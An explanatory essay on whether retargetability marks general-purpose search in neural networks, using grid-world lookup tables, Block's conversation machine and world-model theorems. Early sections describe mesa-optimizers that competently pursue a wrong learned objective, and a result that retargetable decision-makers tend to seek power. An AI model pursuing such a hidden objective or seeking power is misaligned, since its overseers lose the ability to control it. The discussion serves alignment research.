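# Retargetability and search: systems that have one without the other

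## What search and retargeting mean, and the claim being tested

In artificial intelligence, search means finding a course of action by generating alternatives and choosing among them, as a navigation app does when it compares routes. Retargetability is the degree to which a small edit can make a system pursue a different goal while staying competent. A navigation app is highly retargetable, since the user only has to type another address. Some AI safety researchers treat retargetability as the mark of general-purpose search, meaning search that works for a wide range of goals rather than a single task. This claim is much less obvious for neural networks, whose inner workings nobody wrote down, than for navigation apps. At least one proposal for making AI systems safe depends on it.

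### Why anyone looks for search inside a network

A neural network computes its outputs through a long series of arithmetic operations that depend on numbers called weights. Programmers choose the network's layout and a training procedure, which adjusts the weights until the outputs score well. A good score doesn't show which algorithm the trained network uses. Two networks might steer a robot through the same training mazes equally well, one by using fixed responses and the other by predicting where each move leads and choosing the moves that end at some target.

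The difference can show when the surroundings change. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) imagine an agent that learned to reach doors in mazes where every door happened to be red. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, it may still head for the doors, or it may navigate just as skilfully to the red objects. They worry about the second case, where the agent skilfully pursues the wrong thing. They call a trained model a mesa-optimizer if it searches for outputs that score well on its own objective, meaning the standard it uses to rank candidates. Programmers choose the objective used to score the model in training, but they don't choose the mesa-optimizer's own objective, which is whatever happened to produce good scores during training. The inner alignment problem is making these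 two objectives agree. Outer alignment is the separate problem of choosing a training objective that matches what the programmers intend.

If a network contains a search process with an objective, an engineer could in principle find the objective and overwrite it. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, proposed this in August 2022 in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, under the slogan "Just Retarget the Search". The plan assumes very good interpretability tools, which are methods for working out what the numbers inside a network represent. Engineers would use these tools to find the network's internal concept of what they want it to aim at, such as human values or the user's intention. They would then find the search process and rewire it or set its input so that the concept becomes its target. The inner alignment problem would disappear, because a person would have set the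 objective directly.

Wentworth states two assumptions. The first is that the network ends up with a usable concept of the target. He bases this on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different learners converge on certain concepts because of how the world is. The second is that training produces an internal search process that is "general-purpose (i.e. retargetable)". Wentworth here treats "general-purpose" and "retargetable" as interchangeable, which is the claim being tested.

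He acknowledges that someone still has to choose the right target, and he would not trust the method on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target would be fatal. Engineers would probably also have to repeat the retargeting throughout training, before a misaligned search has fully formed. He suggests that a system with no retargetable search may not be very dangerous. But this is reassuring only if dangerous intelligence requires retargetable search, so the link between search and retargetability matters to the reassurance as well as to the plan.

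Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* that he expects the search assumption to fail in the systems that matter. He and Wentworth disagreed about whether good heuristics, the rules or estimates that tell a search where to look first or what to skip, serve only a single goal. They also disagreed about whether someone who fully understood an adult's brain and could edit it could easily retarget that person's search. Shah expected not. Wentworth thought basically yes, since people take on arbitrary jobs all the time, though he added that the result would be quite unlike a normal human.

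### Two definitions of search

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "optimizer". Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Behaviour alone does not make something an optimizer. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no algorithm, and the search was done by the person who designed it. An image classifier, too, is usually a product of optimization that does not optimize anything itself. TreeQN, a game-playing network, does qualify because its designers built it to evaluate moves partly by looking ahead through a tree of predicted states.

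Under the process definition, a system that acts is searching when it generates candidate actions or plans at run time and selects among them by an objective. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) compares a memorized book of optimal chess openings with a much shorter program that looks through the consequences of moves and might arrive at the same openings. Only the program searches by this definition, even if somebody searched for a very long time to write the book. The book is an example of precomputed search, in which the search is done before the system runs and the system only reads out the stored results.

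Wentworth instead defines general-purpose search by its inputs and outputs. Under this functional definition, search is whatever takes in a goal from a broad class and returns a plan that achieves it, however it does so. He found that sceptics of his proposal pictured a machine that generates complete candidate plans and discards the bad ones. He argued in *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), a follow-up he posted as johnswentworth, that people rarely plan like that. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store notices that her calendar is tight and that shops are plentiful, so she fixes a time first and then takes whichever shop is close, without ever comparing whole trips. Evaluating consequences is still how an observer checks whether the process worked.

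Two commenters on the follow-up questioned this use of the word "search". Alex Turner asked why not call it planning. Wentworth answered that he did want readers to think of standard search algorithms, because those don't propose and discard whole plans either. Oliver Sourbut agreed with most of the post but thought the definition slightly too wide. It seems to include the matrix inversion that fits a line to data, a fixed calculation that accepts any data set and returns the best fit without weighing alternatives. He would reserve "search" for algorithms that weigh proposals, which is close to the process definition.

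Under the functional definition, a general-purpose search process is retargetable by definition, so half of the claim is true without examining any system. The process accepts any goal from a broad class, so replacing one goal with another is a small edit. It also stays competent after the edit, because the definition requires it to produce a plan that works. (A larger machine built around the process might still give it only one goal, but that limit belongs to the machine.) Whether search must be retargetable is a substantive question only under the process definition. A system that meets that definition might generate and compare plans very well while its objective is spread across so many of its parts that no small edit can change it. However, a search that splits its task into subproblems must at least be able to direct itself at each of them.

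It is unclear whether "search" has a useful definition. NicholasKees and janus, who wanted to find search inside transformers, the networks behind today's language models, concluded that "we don't even know what 'search' is". Some algorithms clearly count, such as Monte Carlo tree search, which samples continuations of a game and concentrates on the promising ones. People disagree about whether natural selection counts, or gradient descent, the usual training procedure for networks. An image classifier narrows an enormous range of pictures down to one label, but that does not seem to be the worrying kind of optimization. A chess player may look for threats before looking for moves. She is then searching over constraints on a solution, and an investigator who checked a network only for candidate moves would miss this kind of search.

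Widening the definition of search does not obviously help. Binary search discards half of the remaining options at each step, while gradient descent keeps modifying a single option. A definition loose enough to cover both amounts to "some options go in, they change, and one comes out", which gives an investigator very little to look for. These doubts matter most for trained networks, because when people can read a program's code, they can usually tell whether it generates alternatives and compares them.

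### Retargetability as a quantity

"Retargetable" is also empty until one adds some conditions. If any edit is allowed, every program qualifies: delete it and write a different one. If competence does not matter, every program qualifies again, badly. So four parameters need fixing:

- the class of goals $G$;
- the kind of edit $E$, which may touch inputs, weights, lines of code or activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes as it runs), but may not include retraining;
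- the largest edit size $k$;
- the level of competence $c$ that the system must keep.

The retargetability of a system $S$ is then

$$R(S)=\frac{\#\{\,g\in G:\ \text{some } e\in E \text{ with } \mathrm{size}(e)\le k \text{ gives } \mathrm{score}(e(S),g)\ge c\,\}}{\#G}$$

$e(S)$ is the system after the edit, and the score measures how well it achieves $g$, such as the share of attempts in which it succeeds. $R$ is the share of goals in the class that a small enough edit can give the system without reducing its skill too much. This definition is the report's own and assumes a finite class of goals; for an infinite class, a weighting of the goals would have to replace the count. A system that pursues one goal in the class well, and that no permitted edit can redirect, scores $1/\#G$, because the goal it already has needs no edit.

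Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, have a formal notion of the same name with a different job. They want to know what most settings of a decision procedure lead to. In their simplified Pac-Man game, a ghost kills Pac-Man at once, or he escapes and ends up with a cherry or an apple. Let $A$ contain only death and $B$ the two fruits, and let $f(A\mid\theta)$ be the probability that the procedure ends in $A$ when its parameter is $\theta$. The procedure is simply retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if there is one fixed rearrangement $\phi$ of the parameter such that, for every $\theta$,

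$$f(B\mid\theta)<f(A\mid\theta)\ \Rightarrow\ f(A\mid\phi\cdot\theta)<f(B\mid\phi\cdot\theta).$$

Suppose Pac-Man takes whichever ending has the highest utility, and death has 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0. Swapping the numbers for death and the cherry sends him to the cherry. Of the six ways to assign those three numbers, two favour death and four favour a fruit. Turner and Tadepalli prove more generally that if $n$ rearrangements each turn every setting that favours $A$ into one that favours $B$, and never produce the same setting twice, then at least $n$ times as many settings favour $B$ as favour $A$. Staying alive keeps more endings open, which explains the paper's title.

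None of this depends on how the procedure decides. A procedure that picks an ending at random counts as retargetable, but only trivially, because it favours the two fruits at every setting and there is never anything to reverse. A procedure that reads a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only when the number is 1 also counts. A "stubborn" procedure that always chooses death does not. Under the formula for $R$, with $c$ at 0.9, the random chooser fails for every ending, because no setting makes it choose any given ending more than one time in three. The number-reader is a harder case for anyone who takes retargetability as a sign of search, because its parameter does control whether Pac-Man lives, even though the procedure compares nothing.

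In machine learning, Turner and Tadepalli apply retargetability to the training process, which means changing the reward, training again, and seeing what the new policy does. Retargeting by a small edit excludes retraining. Competence does matter to retargetability in their sense, though. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explores too little to learn to leave the first room of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, so no change of reward can retarget it in this sense to anything outside that room. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable. That may well be right about training, but it leaves open what a small edit can do to a trained network.

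### A grid and three questions

The grid below is a toy problem that illustrates the definitions. It has five rows and five columns. S marks the start, G the goal, and # a wall. The allowed moves are up, down, left and right.

```
     1  2  3  4  5
1    S  .  .  #  G
2    .  #  .  #  .
3    .  #  .  .  .
4    .  #  .  .  .
5    .  .  .  .  .
```

Breadth-first search is about the simplest algorithm that solves it. The program keeps a queue of cells to explore and records, for each cell it reaches, which cell it came from. It starts at (1,1), meaning row 1, column 1. The cells (1,2) and (2,1) are one move away, so both join the queue. The program reaches (1,3) from (1,2) and (3,1) from (2,1), but the wall at (2,2) blocks it from both cells. It reaches (2,3) and (4,1) three moves from the start, and (3,3) and (5,1) four moves from the start. It is now extending two different routes at once,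 one through the gap at the top and one down the left edge. The top route reaches G after eight moves, and the program uses its records to recover the path: right, right, down, down, right, right, up, up.

This counts as search under the process definition. The candidates are partial routes, and the objective is to reach G in as few moves as possible. The only part of that objective written as a line of code is the test "is this cell G?" The preference for short routes comes from the order of the queue, so even this textbook case meets the requirement for an explicit objective imperfectly.

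Retargeting it takes one edit. When the goal is changed from (1,5) to (5,1), the same code returns four moves down. Naming one of the grid's 20 open cells takes fewer than five bits, whereas the eight-move path takes 16, at two bits a move. A complete set of instructions for one goal, with a move for each of the other 19 cells, takes 38 bits. The size limit $k$ has to be large enough for an edit to name the new goal but too small for it to contain the path, so that the system still has to work out the path itself.

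Three questions apply to this program and to every system compared with it:

1. Which goals can a small edit point it at, and how competent does it stay?
2. Does it generate and compare alternatives at run time?
3. Does it still reach its goals when the environment changes and nobody retrains it?

One edit can point breadth-first search at any of the 20 open cells, and it always returns a shortest path, so $R=1$ even under the strictest standard of competence. It generates and compares routes as it runs. If a new wall at (2,3) closes the top route, the program finds the 12-move route down the left edge, along the bottom and up the right side. The stored list of eight moves would hit the new wall on its third step. The program needs an up-to-date map as its world model, the information it uses to predict the effects of moves. With the old map it would fail just as the stored list does, so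 the test is fair only if the system has access to information about the change.

Breadth-first search both searches and is retargetable, as the claim predicts, so it cannot test the claim. A system that took on new goals easily and competently without comparing anything would show that retargetability is not enough for search. A system that compared plans well, and coped when walls moved, but had a goal that no small edit could change, would cast doubt on whether search requires retargetability. The simplest way to try to build the first kind of system is to run breadth-first search in advance for all 20 goals and keep only the answers.

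## A table with one entry for every goal

Breadth-first search can run in advance, once for each of the grid's 20 open cells as the goal. Each run stores one move for every other cell, which makes 20 × 19 = 380 moves in total. There are four possible moves, so each entry takes 2 bits and the table takes 760 bits. The later arithmetic is simpler if all 25 cells are open and the walls are thin partitions between neighbouring cells. The table then needs a move for each of 25 starting cells and 24 other goals, so it has 600 entries and takes 150 bytes, about the size of a text message.

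Suppose there is a single partition, between (1,3) and (1,4). A few of the 600 entries are:

| Current cell | Goal (1,5) | Goal (5,1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | right | down |
| (1,2) | right | down |
| (1,3) | down | down |
| (2,3) | right | down |

The program that uses the table looks up the entry for the current cell and goal, makes that move, and repeats the lookup from the new cell. From (1,1) with the goal (1,5), it goes right, right, down, right, right, up, which is as short as any route round the partition. If someone changes the goal to (5,1) halfway, the next entry comes from another column and the program heads for the new target at once. The edit is still under five bits and the table returns a shortest route to every goal, so its retargetability $R$ is 1, the same as for breadth-first search. But the program never compares two routes, and it holds only the next move rather than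 a complete route.

The table does worse when the environment changes. If someone removes the partition, the program still reaches (1,5), but it takes six moves when four would be enough. If someone adds a partition between (2,3) and (2,4), the program reaches (2,3), reads "right", bumps into the partition, and repeats this forever. But if someone moves the program to any other cell, it reads that cell's entry and continues, which a stored list of six moves could not do.

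### Adding the walls to the index

A large enough table can also handle moving walls. The grid has 40 inner edges, 20 between horizontal neighbours and 20 between vertical ones. Each edge may or may not have a partition, so there are $2^{40}$ layouts, about 1.1 trillion. Storing a 150-byte table for each layout takes about 165 terabytes, which would fit on a dozen large hard drives. (Some layouts cut cells off from each other, and the entries for unreachable goals can contain anything.) The program now takes the layout as input along with the cell and the goal, but it still makes one lookup per move and compares nothing.

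This table passes the moved-wall test for every layout of the grid if it gets an up-to-date map, which breadth-first search also needs. The two systems make the same move in every case if they use the same rule for breaking ties. But breadth-first search takes only a few hundred characters of code, and changing one number makes it work on a 6 × 6 grid. A table for that grid, which has 60 inner edges, would need about 363 exabytes, some two million times as much as the 5 × 5 version.

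### The search that filled the table

One objection is that somebody had to fill the table. If breadth-first search did it, with 25 runs for each layout, a computer doing a million runs a second would need more than ten months. The table is competent only because of that earlier search, so perhaps it does not separate retargetability from search and only moves the search earlier.

Philosophers have argued about a similar machine for decades. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, mentioned the idea in passing in 1956, and Ned Block worked it out in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block was arguing against the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. He imagines a large team of programmers who list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which at least one party's contributions make sense. To keep the character consistent, they might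 write the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. A judge types a sentence, and the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types its second sentence. After the judge's next remark, it looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on for the hour. According to Block, the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", and all the intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers.

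Block argues that the same can't be said of every machine that people designed, because a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own, whoever built it. But if his conversation machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers had already thought of that pun as a reply to that exact conversation. Similarly, on the grid, breadth-first search can find a route that its programmer never considered, whereas an earlier search picked every move in the table for a specific cell, goal and layout.

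Block says in a footnote that the machine's history is not what makes it unintelligent. A machine with the same recordings that came about by cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent, because its information processing would be just as elementary. History doesn't matter for the grid's table either. If 1,200 random bits happened to form the correct table, it would work in exactly the same way, even though no search had produced it.

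Whether a search produced a system is a separate question from whether the system searches when it runs. The objection is right that a search produced any realistic table, but people who look for search inside a trained network must mean something other than its origin. An optimization process produced every trained network, so if origin were enough, they would all count as searching and there would be nothing left to look for. The process definition applies only to what a system does when it runs, and under that definition the table does not search.

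Looking up an entry is not search in the sense used here, although Block calls his machine a string-searcher. The machine looks through a list for a recording that matches the conversation so far. It doesn't compare replies to find the better one, because the programmers chose the replies when they made the list. Block also describes a version that stores the conversations as a branching tree and follows the branch that matches the judge's words, so it doesn't need to scan a list of whole conversations. The grid table can avoid scanning altogether by calculating the address of its entry from the cell and the goal.

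Several replies to Block defend behavioural tests of intelligence. One is that his machine would be far too big. Block cites an estimate of $10^{30}$ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes that $10^{15}$ of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. This gives $10^{1500}$ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that logical possibility is enough for an argument about what intelligence is. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber takes the objection from memorization seriously but rejects it. His 2015 post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* introduces the paper "There can be no Turing-Test–passing memorizing machines". This dispute hardly matters for the grid, because the 150-byte table is trivial to build and the 165-terabyte one is merely expensive. Anyone who finds Block's example too far-fetched to rely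 on can use these tables instead.

The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami gives another reply in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), where he argues that the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour and not in its inner processes. Whether or not he is right about conversation, the large table has no such fault on the grid. It behaves identically to breadth-first search, so any difference between them has to be internal.

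Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that intelligence should mean responding sensibly while avoiding an exponential explosion, in which each extra step multiplies the resources required. Block answered that this concedes his point, because the amended definition depends on what happens inside the system. He also thought the definition was ambiguous, because some variant of his machine might pass if postponing the explosion is enough, and people might fail if a system has to avoid it altogether. For the grid, Dennett's condition excludes the table on any reasonable reading, since each inner edge doubles the table's size. But the condition only requires a system to use resources economically, not to compare alternatives.

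### How many problems make a method general

Block was arguing against a definition of intelligence by inputs and outputs. John Wentworth's functional definition of general-purpose search is also a definition by inputs and outputs, and it soon met the same counterexample. Wentworth defined search this way in the comments on Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (August 2022), which argued that training is less likely to produce search than many alignment researchers believed. A commenter objected that the definition was "far too broad", since it seemed to include lookup tables and perhaps every way of solving anything. Wentworth replied that it excludes "methods specific to a small number of problems". He added that AI researchers have historically used the word in his sense, and that this sense is the one that matters in arguments about mesa-optimizers.

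The reply works against a small table, such as one that stores the way to a single cell, but not obviously against a large one. The 165-terabyte table covers about 660 trillion combinations of layout, start and goal, which nobody would call a small number of problems. There is also no natural size at which a table starts to qualify, since going from one layout to a trillion only adds more rows of the same kind.

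Perhaps Wentworth meant that each row is specific to one problem, however many rows there are. That would exclude tables of every size, but it would require looking inside the system to see whether it consists of rows, and the functional definition was supposed to apply "however it does so". Dennett's amendment ran into the same difficulty. A definition by inputs and outputs can exclude the table only by using part of the process definition.

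It can even be unclear what counts as a row. Alfred Harwood's *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025) is a post about how long a program has to be to store a function's values. A commenter there pointed out that many programs are hybrids, which do some calculation on the input and then look up the result. The reply was that there is a spectrum of efficiency, but a lookup table still has a distinctive structure because one can point to the row for any given input. A hybrid is easy to make on the grid. A square has eight symmetries, so a program can turn or mirror each layout into a standard position, look up the move there, and turn the move back. This replaces part of the table with calculation and cuts it to roughly 21 terabytes, but the program still doesn't compare routes.

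A table has to grow quickly to handle a wider class of goals. Suppose the robot must reach one cell without entering a certain other cell. The 600-entry table works only where its stored route already avoids the forbidden cell. A table that covers every choice of one forbidden cell needs 600 × 23 = 13,800 entries, and one that covers any set of forbidden cells needs about 5 billion entries, or 1.3 gigabytes, for a single layout. Breadth-first search needs one extra line of code to skip the forbidden cells. No finite number of goals seems to be enough to rule out a table, since a broader class makes the table larger but not impossible.

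Requiring an infinite class separates breadth-first search from a finite table only if we idealize the computer's memory. A finite table can answer only finitely many questions, whereas breadth-first search is correct for grids of any size. But a real computer also runs out of memory at some size, so the claim has to be that the program would stay correct if it had more. Block considered the same argument for people, who can't pass a five-hundred-year Turing test because they die. He granted that people have an unlimited capacity under some idealization, but said that describing the idealization means describing the mechanism. Likewise, saying what breadth-first search would do with more memory requires looking at how it works.

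### The argument from compactness

In practice, tables can be ignored because nobody expects to find a 165-terabyte table inside a neural network. Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that training is generally biased towards simpler programs. A program that searches for good behaviour can be much shorter than one that spells the behaviour out, since it only has to encode how to find it. Vendrov quotes their argument and a stronger claim by Wentworth, who thought one could probably rule out a mass of situation-specific computations to the extent that it is less compact than a search process with simple objectives.

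The part about tables is hard to dispute when the class of problems is large. Harwood notes that clever encoding can shrink a table, but that even with a maximally efficient code the table grows with its number of entries. Storage capacity also limits very large tables, regardless of any bias towards simplicity. A network with a billion weights of 16 bits each holds 2 gigabytes, so the full grid table is more than 80,000 times too large for it. If such a network solved all the layouts, it could not be storing the table entry by entry.

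Search saves space only when there are so many layouts and goals that the table would be larger than the search program. With one layout and 25 goals, the table takes 150 bytes, and a breadth-first search program may well be longer. The table is also faster, since it finds each move in a single lookup, while the search may have to visit most of the grid.

Vendrov's objection is mainly about speed. He says the shortest program for a task is usually some kind of search, but only if computing time doesn't matter. (The shortest sorting program is probably one that shuffles the list at random until it is in order.) When a network is trained, the designer fixes the number of steps and the memory, and training adjusts the weights to get the best approximate answer within those limits. Any computation used to evaluate candidates can't be used to run a better policy directly. Vendrov thinks the result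 might well be "a diffuse bundle of heuristics". He makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as navigating randomized mazes, where a network might learn to search.

A commenter defended a version of the compactness argument that does not need training to look for short programs. On this view, behaviours with short descriptions occupy more of the space of possible weights, so a process that starts at a random point and selects for good behaviour will tend to land on them. Vendrov replied that this needs extra assumptions, because if a model is just a square grid of numbers, almost every random choice of those numbers has no shorter description than the numbers themselves. They seem to disagree about which notion of simplicity gradient descent favours, and neither had measurements of whether training favours search in particular.

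Besides compactness, Wentworth gives other arguments for search, including that solving one problem usually means solving various subproblems. In the comments on his post about general-purpose search, Thane Ruthenis added that the real world is biased towards such search because agents in it frequently have to solve problems. That is a fair point against tables, which have no entry for a problem that nobody added in advance.

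Even if all of this is right, it only shows that training is very unlikely to produce a large table. Such a table would still be retargetable without searching, so retargetability doesn't logically imply search. A retargetable network that is too small to be a table doesn't have to search either, because it could be something in between, such as a learned policy that compresses the table into general rules. How reliably retargetability indicates search in trained networks depends on how common these intermediate cases are.

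### Two traits that a table can have

Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, has tried to identify what separates optimizers from lookup tables. He defines an optimizer as something that reliably steers a broad set of starting states to one specific end state, and he gives it two traits, retargetability and robustness. He too limits retargetability to simple changes to a small part, because anyone can retarget a table by rewriting all of it. Robustness means reaching the goal from a wide range of starting states.

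By these standards, Gao says, a table trained with a little reinforcement learning is neither robust nor retargetable. A table trained with a "galactic" amount, enough to make its entry for every possible starting state optimal, is robust but still not retargetable. A big search loop is very retargetable, and its robustness depends on how hard it searches. He adds that a table is never robust with normal amounts of computing, so the comparison is mainly a thought experiment.

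Gao's tables have only one goal, and for those he is right. A table for one goal on the grid has 24 entries. If there are no partitions and the goal moves from (1,1) to (5,5), every cell other than those two corners needs a new entry, because the old moves all go up or left and the new ones all go down or right. The edit is therefore as long as the new table. A 600-entry table with its goal set to (1,1) behaves exactly like the single-goal table, but changing one number sends it to (5,5). Gao himself says that robustness depends only on what a system does, while retargetability depends on how it is built.

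But this also means his two traits don't distinguish search from tables once a table has a goal index. The 600-entry table reaches its goal from every start, and changing five bits gives it another goal. Gao has also considered a more formal version, in which a system is retargetable if a simple rule can turn it into a system with a different goal. He saw that "train a new network from scratch" might count as a simple rule, and suggested also counting the time the rule takes. The table meets this version too, because writing a different number in the goal index is simple and takes almost no time.

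The goals in the table share no machinery. Each has its own 48 bits, and deleting the entries for one goal leaves the others untouched. Gao mentions that different goals tend to reuse the same strategies and circuitry. In breadth-first search, by contrast with the table, every goal uses all of the code, and the goal is a tiny addition. Checking how much machinery the goals share would therefore be a better test for a table than checking whether the goal can be changed. It would not be a test for search, though, because a shared rule can still pick a move without comparing moves.

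### The map inside the table

The goals all concern the same grid, which matters because of a theorem from Google DeepMind. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent competent over a wide enough range of goals contains a recoverable model of its environment. The paper presents this result as completing a set of three related problems. Planning works out a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, from a goal and a world model. Inverse reinforcement learning works out the goal from a policy and a world model. The new result works out the world model from the policy and its goals.

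The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states, and the agent can see the current state. The chance that an action leads from one state to another stays the same over time. There are at least two actions, and the agent can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions. The agent is a fixed rule that takes the history so far and a goal and returns an action.

The goals can be more complicated than reaching a cell. A simple goal is to be in a certain state, or take a certain action there, either now, at the next step, or eventually. Goals can also be sequences of subgoals that the agent has to achieve in order, and the number of subgoals is the depth $n$. They can also include alternatives, such as repairing a machine or else finding an engineer and reporting the fault. The agent need not be perfect, but for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success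 must be at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best chance any agent could have.

Let $P$ be the true probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $\hat P$ the estimate recovered from the agent. For $n>1$, Richens and colleagues show that

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If an action works 80 per cent of the time, and the agent achieves at least 90 per cent of the best possible success rate on goals up to depth 101, the estimate is within about 6 percentage points. At depth 10,001 it is within 0.6 points. For any $\delta$ below 1, the error shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so even a rather incompetent agent must contain an accurate model if its goals are deep enough. The model can still leave out rare events, because the error can be large relative to a very small $P$.

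The proof offers the agent bets. Suppose the floor is slippery, so that moving right from (2,2) succeeds with some unknown probability and otherwise leaves the robot in place. The robot gets a goal with two alternatives. It can open with "right" and then succeed at most $k$ times in ten attempts to move right from (2,2), or open with "up" and then succeed more than $k$ times. Its opening move shows which alternative it is pursuing. If the true probability is 0.8, a perfect agent bets on "more than $k$" for every $k$ up to 7, because eight or more successes have a chance of about 68 per cent. At $k=8$ it switches to "at most $k$", which now has a chance of about 62 per cent. The switch comes at 8 out of 10, so the estimate is 0.8. An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late, which causes the error in the estimate.

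The procedure uses only the agent's first action under different goals, so nobody has to look inside the agent. The same procedure works for every agent and environment that meet the assumptions. The agent doesn't need to be good at every goal, because the proof uses only a small family of these bets.

Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified procedure on agents that don't meet the theorem's assumptions. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and trained agents on records of random behaviour in it. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem didn't apply to them. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their error fell with the depth of the goals the agents could handle, at roughly the rate in the formula. The test used only one small artificial environment, but the result suggests that the conclusion doesn't depend on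 near-perfect competence.

The 600-entry table is too simple for the theorem. Its goals have depth 1, and it keeps no record of earlier attempts, so it could not place the bets. It still illustrates the idea, and more directly. When the goal is a cell's right-hand neighbour and no partition separates the two, the shortest route is one step and the entry is "right". If there is a partition, the entry must be something else, because "right" would leave the robot bumping into it forever. In the example layout, the entry at (1,2) for the goal (1,3) is "right", while the entry at (1,3) for the goal (1,4) is "down". With 20 such lookups, and 20 more for the neighbours below, anyone can recover the complete map. This assumes that the table stores shortest routes and that every cell is reachable, since the entry for an unreachable neighbour could be anything.

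The result of the 40 lookups is consistent with a second theorem in the same paper. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent whose goals must all come true immediately after its first action can be perfect without containing any information about the transition probabilities. The table's goal is different because the agent only has to reach the neighbour eventually. If the goal were to be in the right-hand neighbour after exactly one move, a partition in between would make it impossible, and every answer would be equally good. A program that always replied "right" would then be perfect on every layout and would contain no map. The table's entries carry information about the partitions because they also have to give the way round them.

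The table contains a world model, in the sense of information from which one can predict the effects of actions, but the program doesn't use it to plan. The program reads one entry at a time, and the 40 facts about partitions can be recovered only by someone who knows which entries to combine. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that their theorem proves only that the policy contains a world model, not that the policy uses it for planning or anything else. A system able to pursue so many goals must therefore have a model of the world, at least under the theorem's assumptions, but it doesn't have to use that model to search.

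The original proof does not cover agents that see only part of their environment or agents that sometimes act at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to both, and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to recover a world model. This strengthens the case that realistic systems contain world models, but does not show what those systems do with them.

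Competence at many goals also doesn't guarantee competence in a changed environment. Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, meaning a model of which variables influence which. Combining the two results, Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. The small table is a crude example. It is perfect for all 25 goals and contains a complete map of the partitions, but one new partition can leave an agent using it stuck at (2,3).

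## Policies that take the goal as an input

A goal-conditioned policy is a learned rule that takes the current state and a goal as inputs and returns an action. Researchers write it as $\pi(a\mid s,g)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$ when the goal is $g$. The grid's 600-entry table also has this form, with probability 1 for each stored move. But a neural network uses the same weights for every goal, so training it to reach one cell can change the actions it takes to reach another.

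The neural-network version goes back to Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*. An ordinary value function estimates how much reward an agent will collect from a given state onwards, but this estimate is useless once the goal changes. Schaul and colleagues added the goal as a second input and wrote the function as $V(s,g;\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. To train it efficiently, they split the observed values into one vector for each state and one for each goal, then trained a network to produce those vectors. On the 5 × 5 grid, a full list of values has 25 × 25 = 625 numbers. If vectors of three numbers are enough to reproduce it, the 50 vectors take 150 numbers, and every goal uses the same state vectors. The paper showed that such a function can give useful values for goals that were not in its training data.

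An agent can act on these values by moving to whichever neighbouring cell has the highest value for the current goal. Under a literal reading of the process definition this is search, because the agent compares up to four candidate moves by an objective, but it is search only in a very weak sense. The grid's table would also become a search program if it stored distances instead of moves and the program stepped to the neighbour with the smallest distance. The routes would be just as short as before, and all the looking ahead would still have happened before the program ran. For a trained policy, it is more useful to ask whether it works out anything beyond the next move at run time.

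### Training on failed attempts

The simplest reward depends only on whether the agent has reached the goal. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) shows why this is a problem with a toy example. The state is a string of $n$ bits, each action flips one bit, and the goal is another string. The agent gets a reward of −1 on every step until the two strings match. With more than 40 bits, an untrained agent practically never reaches the goal, so it gets −1 on every step and a standard algorithm learns nothing.

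"Hindsight Experience Replay" goes back over a failed attempt as though the place where it ended had been the goal. The paper gives the example of a hockey shot that misses the net on the right but would have gone in if the net had been further to the right.

On the grid, suppose there is a partition between (1,3) and (1,4), and an untrained policy starts at (1,1) with the goal (1,5). It wanders for six moves and stops at (3,2). A move earns 0 if it ends on the goal and −1 otherwise:

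| Move | From | To | Reward for goal (1,5) | Reward for goal (3,2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | (1,1) | (1,2) | −1 | −1 |
| right | (1,2) | (1,3) | −1 | −1 |
| right (bump) | (1,3) | (1,3) | −1 | −1 |
| down | (1,3) | (2,3) | −1 | −1 |
| down | (2,3) | (3,3) | −1 | −1 |
| left | (3,3) | (3,2) | −1 | 0 |

The algorithm stores twelve records, six for the moves with the original goal and six for the same moves with (3,2) as the goal. The relabelled records are as accurate as the originals, because the goal influences which moves the agent picks but not where a move leads.

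Learning then works backwards from the last row. The value of a move is its reward plus the value of the best known move from the next cell (ignoring the usual discount on later rewards). For the goal (3,2), "left" from (3,3) is worth 0, "down" from (2,3) is worth −1, and "down" from (1,3) is worth −2. Bumping into the partition is worth −3, because it uses a move and leaves the agent where it was. "Right" from (1,1) is worth −4. The shortest route from (1,1) is down, down, right, and its first move is worth −2, but the agent has to discover that from other attempts.

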